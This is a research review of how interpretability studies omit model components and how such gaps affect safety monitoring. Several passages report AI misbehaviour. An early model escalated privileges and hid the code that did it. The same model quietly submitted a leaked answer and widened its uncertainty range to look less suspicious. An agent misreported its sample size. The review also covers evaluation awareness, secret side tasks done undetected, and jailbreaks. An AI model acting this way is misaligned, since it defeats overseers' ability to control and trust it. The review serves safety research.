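Some omissions are visible only in a paper's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that runs the code for interpretability research and compares the results with the written claims. They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were repositories written by people.

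More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on whether their plans, results and conclusions were consistent. These figures make the projects look worse than they are, because a project counted as failing if the system reported even one problem in any of three runs, and the checks covered minor faults such as redundant code. The human-written repositories passed about 79% of the individual checks.

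Some of the problems involved missing material. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook file that would not open.

In one of the AI-made replications, the agent measured how well a circuit for completing acronyms matched the original model and reported a correlation of 0.66. The code showed that the agent had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Leaving out the other examples made the result look slightly worse, so the agent was probably not trying to improve the score.

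The person who checked this project did not notice the problem. Across all 30 projects, human reviewers found 87 problems. The AI system found 67 of those and 51 others. Its judgments matched theirs more than 80% of the time, but the agreement rate fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code or could read only the report. People needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and more than three for the human-written repositories, so ordinary peer reviewers would rarely have time for such checks. Bai and colleagues had only one person review each project, and the three reviewers had all co-written the study.

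Code can also reveal mistakes that the original researchers did not know about. CausalGym is a benchmark that compares methods for changing a model's internal activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the two sentences used in each test. The swap changes nothing on 10 of the 29 tasks, because the positions are the same, but on the other 19 the code reads the wrong token for between 12% and 100% of the training pairs.

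The mistake affected the published results. One method, which uses the difference between two average activations, scored 96–100% as high as replacing the whole activation on the 10 unaffected tasks, but 54–71% as high on the other 19. The swapped positions explain the lower scores for this method and for probes, but mostly not for two other methods. A rule requiring disclosure would not have caught the mistake, because the researchers presumably thought they were using the right token. Others could find it because the code was public.

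### Seven examples

The table illustrates how differently some well-known papers and releases handle their omissions, but it does not estimate how common each practice is. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, leaves out special tokens in all its evaluations because some existing SAEs, including Gemma Scope, were not trained on them.

| Source | Omitted or unexplained part | Reason given | Effect measured | Where to find it |
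|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MLPs, when searching for the circuit | Role of later MLPs left for future work | Yes, by removing MLPs | MLP test in an appendix |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE errors | Yes: SAEs do not capture them | Yes, by testing circuits without them | Main text |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Causes of attention patterns | Yes: fixing the patterns makes links linear | Partly, by changing features in the original model | Main text |
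| Lieberum and colleagues | Special tokens, in training and scoring | Not alongside the rule | Later, by Noël and by Delisle and Tan | Main text |
| *SAEBench* | Special tokens, in scoring | Yes: some SAEs were not trained on them | Not alongside the rule | Appendix |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Very large activations, in training | Yes: keeps training stable | Later, by Delisle and Tan | In the paper, but without the cutoff |
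| CausalGym | The intended token, on 19 of 29 tasks | No: coding mistake | Later, in *Whose Effect Is It?* | Only in the code |

*SAEBench* shows how one group's exclusion can spread. It leaves special tokens out when scoring every SAE, which makes the comparison fairer to SAEs that never saw them. But an SAE that handles those tokens well gets no credit for it, so researchers who rely on the benchmark have less reason to train one.

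### Proposed rules for disclosure

Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract should say whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false. An entry for the indirect-object circuit might look like this.

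*Example (invented wording, real results): an assumption about omitted MLPs*

*Assumption: the later MLPs do no work that is specific to choosing the right name.*

*Evidence: removing any one of them had little effect, but removing all eleven lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. This may be partly because such a large change stopped the attention heads from working properly.*

*If the assumption is false: the circuit still describes how attention heads move information about the names, but it leaves out part of the computation.*

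An entry like this would add only a few sentences and would make it harder for people summarizing the paper to describe the circuit as the whole mechanism.

Noël proposes more specific rules for experiments that turn off SAE features. Papers should report where they measured the effect, at how many positions, and the range of results across different ways of training the SAE. They should exclude special tokens before averaging and check that the SAE explains as much variance as expected. They should also divide each effect by the size of the change that caused it. In one of Noël's comparisons, this division alone reversed the result. A trained SAE's rarest features had about 0.7 times the effect of a random SAE's before the correction and about 1.7 times afterwards.

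Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a paper at the language-processing conference ACL. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn the lessons into shared guidelines. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

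Useful criticism of a paper can be hard to find when it appears outside the paper itself. For example, Lan and colleagues mention a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

Lan and colleagues give examples of possible rules, not a final set. Under one, researchers would report how they intervened on the model, along with their ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code, in a standard format that lets an auditor recalculate the results. This would reveal many omissions indirectly, but none of the examples would have researchers list the components they excluded.

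Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check written explanations of circuits. In a demonstration, a simplified account of an indirect-object circuit passed eight of ten checks, including checks for evidence that the circuit was necessary and sufficient. None of the ten covers what was still running outside the circuit. An explanation based only on attention heads could therefore pass them all even if the MLPs' contribution was unknown.

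Conferences already ask about assumptions in general terms. In the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, authors answer whether their abstract and introduction match their results and whether the paper discusses its limitations. Under the guidelines, they should also state important assumptions. But their answers can be very brief. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, answers the question about limitations with "Yes" and one sentence on where it discusses them. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their rules to these checklists, but they acknowledge that the answers could become boilerplate.

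### When an omission needs little explanation

Papers can't reasonably be expected to list everything they left out. Every study covers only some prompts, models and components, and a full list would bury the few omissions that matter. Some exclusions, such as padding tokens, can also be harmless. But even a routine exclusion may need a sentence explaining why it suits the model being studied. For example, dropping the first token works well for Llama-3.1-8B but does little for Qwen-2.5-7B.

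Several of the most influential papers report their limits openly. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graphs often fail to explain attention, and show the error nodes. Marks and colleagues reran their tests without SAE errors and reported how much worse the results were. Wang and colleagues published the MLP experiment that shows the largest gap in their account. None of these papers has a formal section on assumptions, which a strict auditor could count against them, but a careful reader can still find out what they leave unexplained.

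Lan and colleagues think it was good for the field to begin without fixed standards, because nobody knew which practices would work. They reject the objection that it is too early for guidelines, but want the first ones to be minimal and easy to revise. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so a paper that just describes which texts activate a feature would not have to follow them.

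An unreported exclusion is hardest to excuse when it affects the evidence for the main claim. A study of attention heads can reasonably ignore MLPs, but if it reports that the heads recover 87% of the model's performance, readers need to know that the MLPs were running during the test.

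## Could safety-relevant computation sit in the excluded parts?

An incomplete analysis could miss something that matters for safety, such as a model's recognition that a request is harmful. There are three claims to separate here, each stronger than the last:

- Safety-relevant information is present in a part that researchers leave out.
- The model uses the information there, so changing the omitted part would change what the model does.
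- Training could move such information into the omitted parts, perhaps because researchers were monitoring the others.

Information about harm is clearly present at the tokens that mark turns in a chat, and there is good evidence that models use it there. Some of it is probably in SAE errors too. Training also affects where safety signals appear, but there is little evidence that it hides them from interpretability tools.

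### Detecting harmful requests from SAE features

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs keep the information needed to recognise a harmful request. They trained probes to detect whether the user wanted something harmful, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. These prompts still counted as harmful even if the model complied.

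The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some prompts harmless by changing the task, for example asking only how many words the text contained. An out-of-distribution test used prompts from other sources, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

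Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A dense probe, which reads the whole activation, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Smith and colleagues compared it with sparse probes, which read only a few SAE features. A probe with one feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse out of distribution. They had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

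One suspected cause of the gap between the sparse probes and the dense one was the SAEs' training data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models were trained on web text formatted as user messages, without model replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs only on chats worked about as well. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, so unfamiliar text was probably not the whole problem.

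A sparse probe can also fail because it uses so few features, even if the SAE has captured everything. Smith and colleagues therefore trained dense probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions. The table shows how far these fell short of a dense probe trained on the original activations.

| Source of the reconstructions | Training data | Similar test prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
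| SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

By this measure, fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution gap. If the figures are differences in AUROC, as they appear to be, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions ranked the wrong prompt higher in about 5% of out-of-distribution pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the dense probe on the original activations.

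The reconstructions therefore keep almost everything a probe needs for familiar prompts but lose something that helps with unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information, which would mean some of it is in the error term. This is the most likely explanation, but the SAEs might instead distort the activations for unfamiliar prompts in ways that mislead the probe. The researchers do not report training a probe on the error term, which would have been a more direct test.

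The comparison also doesn't count how SAEs helped to clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so an SAE feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might have relied on them and generalised less well.

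Smith and colleagues suspect that the sparse probes did worse for a mixture of reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may lack some of the relevant features, or have learned them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones, so training a probe would not favor the relevant ones. Of these, only missing or badly learned features would leave important information in the SAE's error.

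### A comparison on 113 tasks

A much broader study found a pattern similar to the harmful-intent result, so that result may not be specific to one task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. The study used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for most of its results and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

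The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, that person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data would be slightly worse than if SAE probes were not an option. SAE probes gave no average benefit when training data was scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. When they deliberately mislabelled up to half of the training examples, a typical SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

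Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on eight tasks using prompts that differed from the training data, such as prompts in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, as they had in the DeepMind study.

However, a probe can generalise poorly even when the features contain the information it needs. Kantamneni and colleagues looked more closely at three of these tasks, using eight-feature probes. For two of them, keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant improved the score, by 0.024 and 0.052. In those cases the useful information was in one feature, and the other seven made the probe worse. The study's main probes used 16 or 128 features, never the full reconstruction, so we can't tell from its results how much information was in the error.

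Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, because they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Information in the error term can also affect what a model does. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that behaviour suppressed through chosen SAE features can persist through the error term.

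### Safety signals at template tokens

Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format called a chat template. After the user's message, the template adds a few tokens that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's reply. These tokens are the same in every conversation, but unlike a BOS token, they come after the user's message and can attend to it.

Smith and colleagues found that a probe on the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as one that searched the whole prompt. They suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that token.

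In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer signal in the assistant header, the tokens that introduce a reply. They inserted the header every 25 tokens into the assistant's replies in 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, then trained linear probes on the activations at the inserted tokens.

These probes were more than 99.5% accurate in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek. Always answering "harmless" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Probes on the last token of the reply so far did substantially worse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word "assistant" in the header often gave the clearest signal, and a line break gave a much weaker one.

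In that model, Zhang and colleagues found harmful and harmless conversations hard to separate at the start of a reply and easier to separate later. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where a probe worked almost perfectly before the reply began, but the two studies used different models and data. Zhang and colleagues also reduced each activation to two dimensions before making this comparison, which could hide a difference that a probe on the full activation would find.

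These probes show what a model can work out when it sees a header in the middle of a reply. Such headers are unusual, so the same signal may not exist during an ordinary reply.

### Whether models use those signals

Zhang and colleagues also found that inserting the header could make a model stop partway through a harmful reply and refuse. When they started Claude Sonnet 4's reply with 100 tokens of harmful text, the model refused less than 25% of the time. With the header inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

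DeepSeek's model refused less often after the header was inserted, even though a probe on the header still recognised nearly all the harmful replies. The model often did not act on information it contained, so a probe's accuracy is very weak evidence of whether a model will behave safely.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested use more directly, and with the template in its normal place. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens. For each attention head, they measured how much attention the last token before the reply gave to the template, and calculated:

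attention shift = average attention on harmful requests − average attention on harmless requests

Many heads attended clearly more to the template and less to the user's words when the request was harmful.

Leong and colleagues also used activation patching, because attention alone does not show that the template affects the answer. They copied activations from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones and measured how much more likely the models became to comply. Patching the template's activations increased compliance much more than patching the request's. The models' decisions to refuse therefore relied heavily on information gathered at the template tokens.

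Some of this is unavoidable, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, so everything that affects that word has to reach that token. But attention heads there could have taken information directly from the user's words. The attention results suggest that on harmful requests they relied more on information already collected at the template tokens.

Leong and colleagues also found that common jailbreaks disrupted the signs of harmfulness at the template tokens. An analysis that leaves those tokens out could miss both the signal behind a refusal and the reason a jailbreak succeeds.

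### Which SAEs learned from template tokens

An SAE can miss template tokens because researchers exclude them or because its training text contains none. The second happens when an SAE is trained only on ordinary web pages, which have no assistant header.

Gemma Scope's exclusion rule does not mention the template tokens that separate turns. Its SAEs for chat models were trained on text in the chat format, so their training data probably included some of these tokens. But the tokens followed web text instead of real requests, and the data contained no replies. The SAEs would therefore have had few examples of the model's activations on template tokens after a request it is about to refuse.

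Fine-tuning an SAE on real chats should give it examples of the template tokens. In the DeepMind study, this fine-tuning improved the sparse probes, but the published results don't show whether that was because the SAE handled those tokens better.

A rule that excludes all special tokens would also remove only part of a typical header. In Llama's template, the markers around the word "assistant" are special tokens, but "assistant" itself is an ordinary word. An SAE could therefore train on "assistant", where Zhang and colleagues often found the clearest signal, but not on the markers around it. To judge whether an SAE covers the template, readers need to know which tokens were excluded and what kind of text the SAE was trained on.

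### Attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have also linked attention sinks to safety. If someone fine-tunes a chat model on data that includes harmful answers, the model may stop refusing harmful requests. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied how attention sinks change when this happens. For each head, they compared the average attention that other tokens give the sink on two sets of examples. Both sets contain harmful requests, but one pairs them with harmful answers and the other with refusals:

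sink divergence = attention to the sink with harmful answers − attention to the sink with refusals

About half of the heads had a positive divergence. The number of such heads grew as Liu and colleagues added more harmful examples to the fine-tuning data. In a model fine-tuned with an existing defence called Lisa, it rose from 553 with no harmful examples to 580 when half the examples were harmful.

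This is a change of only 27 heads, and it does not show that those heads cause harmful behaviour. Switching heads off is a better test, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. Its introduction and a figure caption say switching off heads with a positive divergence made the model less harmful, while one passage in the results says the model became more harmful.

There is better evidence from the defence that Liu and colleagues designed. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

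new loss = usual loss + λ · average over heads of max(0, sink divergence)

If a head gives the sink 60% of its attention with harmful answers and 50% with refusals, its divergence is 0.10, which adds to the penalty. If the figures are reversed, the head adds nothing. The models gave fewer harmful answers after training with this penalty than with six other defences, including Lisa.

This suggests that attention to sinks affects what a model learns from harmful data. A head that gives the sink more attention gives the rest of the text less, so the safety-relevant change may simply be that some heads take less information from the text. The result does not imply that the sink itself stores anything about harm, which a BOS token at the start of a text cannot do.

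Including the BOS token in an SAE's training would not be enough to reveal such a change. A researcher would have to study the attention patterns, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed.

### Whether training could move safety signals

Training seems to affect where safety signals appear, even when nobody intends it to. Zhang and colleagues think harm signals concentrate in the assistant header because safety training repeatedly teaches models to refuse right after it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also found that safety training changed the model mostly at early token positions and left it close to the original at later ones.

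These signals may therefore end up in places that some interpretability tools handle badly. But this would be a coincidence, because the training did not depend on what the tools could detect.

Developers might also train a model to keep certain features inactive, which is more worrying. Suppose they penalise a "deception" feature whenever it activates. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a way the feature does not detect. The feature would be inactive in both cases, so developers could not use it to tell which had happened.

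Anthropic addresses this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. Anthropic used SAE features to look for problems during training and sometimes fixed what it found, but says it never used the features' activations as a direct training signal.

Indirect pressure is still possible if developers use features to choose between models. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, ten of which are deceptive, and use features to detect and discard eight of those ten. Two of the remaining 92 versions are deceptive, so the check has reduced the proportion of deceptive versions from 10% to about 2%. But the check cannot detect either of those two, so running it again would not help.

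Fixing a faulty training task is safer than selecting models in this way, because it can remove the cause of the bad behaviour. Anthropic describes a case in which a bug left Claude without a tool for deleting files. Claude emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it did so. Fixing the bug would remove the reason for the workaround, whether or not the feature is active in every similar case.

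Anthropic found that post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, often changed how individual features affected the model's behaviour. This made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to features becoming more or less active. An SAE trained on one version of a model may therefore be less reliable on later versions, even if nothing has moved into its error term.

### When features revealed concealment

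SAE features have also picked up some of the behaviour that people worry they might miss. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features related to strategic manipulation were active while it ran the clean-up commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when it wrote the line that triggered the code.

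The features were useful here because the comment gave a plausible innocent explanation. They added less in another case, where the model accidentally saw the answer to a task in a database and submitted it without saying so. The model widened the uncertainty range around its answer to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written in its visible reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone reading that reasoning could have noticed the problem without an SAE.

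None of the worrying features were active when the model wrote the database query that exposed the answer, which fits Anthropic's view that the exposure was accidental.

These cases show that SAEs can detect concealment in a very capable model, but not how often SAEs miss it, because researchers would need another way to find the missed cases.

The fact that a feature is active also doesn't show that it is causing the behaviour. Anthropic tested this on a session in which a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach. But moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. The feature seemed to represent both the risky action and the fact that it was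 bad, so its activity alone could not predict what the model would do.

Another example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for it at the colon after "Assistant", a template token where Anthropic says the model often stores information about its next reply. It used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, though the descriptions can include invented details. In simulated safety tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly without mentioning it in the text, and another 9.4% were unclear.

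To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal directions linked to it. The model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because it cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no clear effect. This is evidence that the model used its awareness of being tested, but Anthropic suppressed the directions throughout the text, so the experiment does not show that the model used it at the colon.

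### What Anthropic's system cards say about coverage

The Mythos Preview card gives a fairly detailed account of how Anthropic searched for problems with SAE features.

| Aspect | What the card reports |
|---|---|
| Layer | One middle layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model |
| Model version | SAE trained on one version from post-training; analyses run on several early versions |
| Concepts | A list chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, plus features noticed during investigations |
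| Transcripts | Samples taken periodically during post-training |
| What raised a flag | A feature whose highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set |
| Human review | The most concerning groups of flagged transcripts |
| SAE error and excluded tokens | Not given in the description of the method |

According to the card, the behaviour it describes may not fully represent the final model. But without the last item in the table, readers can't tell how much of the chosen layer the SAE explained or whether it was trained on template tokens.

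Other methods in the card fill some of these gaps. Activation verbalizers and directions found by comparing pairs of prompts both work on the original activations, so they don't depend on the SAE's reconstruction. But a researcher has to choose a concept before writing the pairs of prompts, and Anthropic found that its direction for evaluation awareness was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

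Anthropic has gradually expanded its use of these methods. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" SAE features, attribution graphs and an early form of the verbalizer. By April, it was monitoring training transcripts on a larger scale than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes the analysis of model internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Anthropic also reports there that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

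Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that these assessments could miss things. It warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These warnings cover Anthropic's assessment as a whole, so they don't show how much any one interpretability method leaves out.

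The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a score for how strongly internal evidence links evaluation awareness to the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scoring. An AI investigator studies each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness is not connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

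This scale usefully separates presence from apparent use. But the judge infers the connection from the evidence, which is a weaker test than changing the model's activations and seeing whether its choice changes. cheema also criticises the card for including little information about how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

According to the card, the lowest score, 1, means that evaluation awareness is "absent from the readouts", which are the results from the interpretability tools. It could still be present in something those tools do not read.

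## How can an analysis measure what it left out?

Researchers can run experiments on an omitted part even if they cannot interpret it. They can ablate it, patch random pieces of it, train a probe on it, or fit a second dictionary to it. Each test misses some effects, so a part that looks unimportant in one may matter in another. Some researchers instead build models or take them apart in ways that leave less unexplained, but the models are mostly much smaller than the ones people use.

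### Ablating each side in turn

A circuit divides a model into the chosen components and everything else, which researchers call the complement. Ablating the complement gives the faithfulness score, F. Ablating the circuit while the complement keeps running gives completeness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines as:

completeness = (m(complement) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

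If the two sides simply added up their contributions, F and completeness would sum to 1, so it helps to read them together.

*Example (invented numbers): reading the two scores together*

*The full model scores 4.0, and it scores 0 with everything ablated. A circuit alone scores 3.6, so F = 0.9. If the complement alone scores 0.4, completeness is 0.1, and the circuit seems to do nearly all the work. If the complement alone scores 2.8, completeness is 0.7 and the sum is 1.6. Each side can then do most of the task without the other, so the complement probably contains backups. A sum well below 1 would mean that the two sides need each other.*

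About 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal on both scores for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit itself, on 75 circuits in Pythia models. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. The paper gives those six a completeness of 0.998 because a high score is good on its scale. Readers comparing completeness scores across papers need to check whether high or low is better in each.

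If patching a circuit's connections causes a large drop in faithfulness, the circuit may still be only part of the mechanism. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), patching just the 20 top-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested, but reproducing the behaviour often required a large circuit.

The drop may not even be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up, drawn from the complement:

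necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Most circuits passed this test. But when the researchers used integrated gradients to find circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of them an attention sink. A circuit may therefore score well on completeness only because it includes parts that every task needs.

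Both scores also omit anything the researchers did not treat as a possible component. The Llama test used MLP neurons, so it does not measure what the attention heads contribute.

F depends on how large a circuit the researcher chooses. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore measure F at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. The best possible result is 0, which means the circuit matches the model at every size. They also trained a model to use a known circuit, so they could check directly which connections a method missed. This test is much stronger, but it works only on a model built for the purpose.

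### Patching random subsets

Ablating all the omitted components together cannot show whether a fast estimate ranked an important one too low. Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic for this. They rank components with AtP*, their improved form of attribution patching, then patch the top 1,024 individually. The diagnostic puts an upper limit on the effect of any component outside that group.

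1. Pick a pair of prompts, and put each component into a random set with a small probability p. Kramár and colleagues tried 1% and 3%.
2. Patch the whole set at once and record how much the measure of behaviour changes.
3. Repeat this many times with new sets.
4. For each component, take the average change in the runs that patched it and subtract the average in the runs that did not. The other components' effects roughly cancel out, so the difference, d, estimates the component's own effect.
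5. Find the smallest effect, θ, that the data rule out for every low-ranked component.

Most statistical tests start by assuming that there is no effect. This one assumes that a component has an effect of at least θ and looks for evidence against that. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ:

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the changes in the n₁ runs that patched the component, and s₀ and n₀ are the corresponding values for the other runs. A large t is evidence that the true effect is smaller than θ.

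*Example (invented numbers): limiting one component's effect*

*With p at 1%, 40,000 runs patch a given component about 400 times. The average change is 2.1 in those runs and 2.0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. So d is 0.1, and the bottom of the formula is about 0.05. For a θ of 0.25, t is about 3, so an effect that large is very unlikely. At 99% confidence, the smallest effect the data rule out is about 0.22.*

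The limit for the whole group is the highest limit for any one component. Researchers do not need to correct for testing many components, because they would miss an important one only if its own test went wrong, which should happen at most 1% of the time at 99% confidence.

On a single pair of prompts, the diagnostic found fairly early the most important component that the ranking had missed. On a larger set of prompts, where the ranking had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling as the researchers added runs. The diagnostic took much less computation there than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

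Its main weakness is components that depend on one another. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of such interactions, the average estimate is:

estimate = true effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

Suppose two attention heads back each other up, so that patching either one does nothing but patching both lowers the score by 2. With p at 1%, this changes each head's estimate by only 0.02, so both will probably appear to have little effect. Even if each component's effect is below a low limit, thousands of components could have a large combined effect, so researchers still need to ablate the complement as a whole. Because the diagnostic relies on patching, it also cannot detect a component whose activation is the same on both prompts.

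### Training a probe on the omitted part

Researchers can use a probe to test whether an omitted part contains a particular kind of information. For an SAE, they run the model on labelled examples, subtract each reconstruction x̂ from the activation x, and train a probe on the error alone. For comparison, they can train the same kind of probe separately on x and on x̂, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful requests.

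If the probe succeeds, the information is in the error. But the SAE's features may contain it too.

*Example (invented numbers): a signal in both places*

*A direction for "harmful request" has a strength of 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The SAE has a feature for it, but gives it a strength of only 4. The error then has a strength of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the others. A probe on the error could be perfectly accurate, even though the SAE did not miss the signal.*

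The result is more worrying if a probe succeeds on the error and fails on the reconstruction. Even then, this result does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher could change the error only along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. The test may also be too small to reveal a weak signal. With 200 test examples split evenly between two answers, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the probe could be slightly better than chance. To check the test's sensitivity, researchers can add an artificial signal to the error and find out how strong it must be before the probe detects it.

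A failed probe also does not show that the model can work without the omitted part. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token has the same activations in every text, so no probe on them could distinguish two texts, but zeroing a few of them can ruin a model's predictions.

### Fitting a second dictionary

A probe can detect only what the researcher has thought to look for. A second dictionary, trained on what the first failed to reconstruct, might reveal something unexpected. But it will also fail to reconstruct some of its input, as did the SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on parts of the reconstruction error.

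Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used a second dictionary to look for unusual behaviour in a new model. They fitted it to the part of the new model's activations that features shared by other models could not predict, rather than to a single SAE's error.

They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on four of the models at once, by running them all on the same texts. They then ran all five models on new texts, and fitted a matrix D to predict the fifth model's activations, h, from the feature activations, z, that the dictionary computed from the other four. The second dictionary learned from what remained:

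remainder = h − Dz

The remainder was 59% of the variance with Mistral as the new model and 73% with Qwen.

To test the method, Wu and Che fine-tuned the new models to pursue odd goals: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the second dictionary's features by how much more active they were when a model pursued its goal than in ordinary answers. In all six runs, a feature for the planted goal came first. For Mistral, they also tried two other dictionaries, and the best matching feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the six top directions while the models wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, but it could also make the answers generic.

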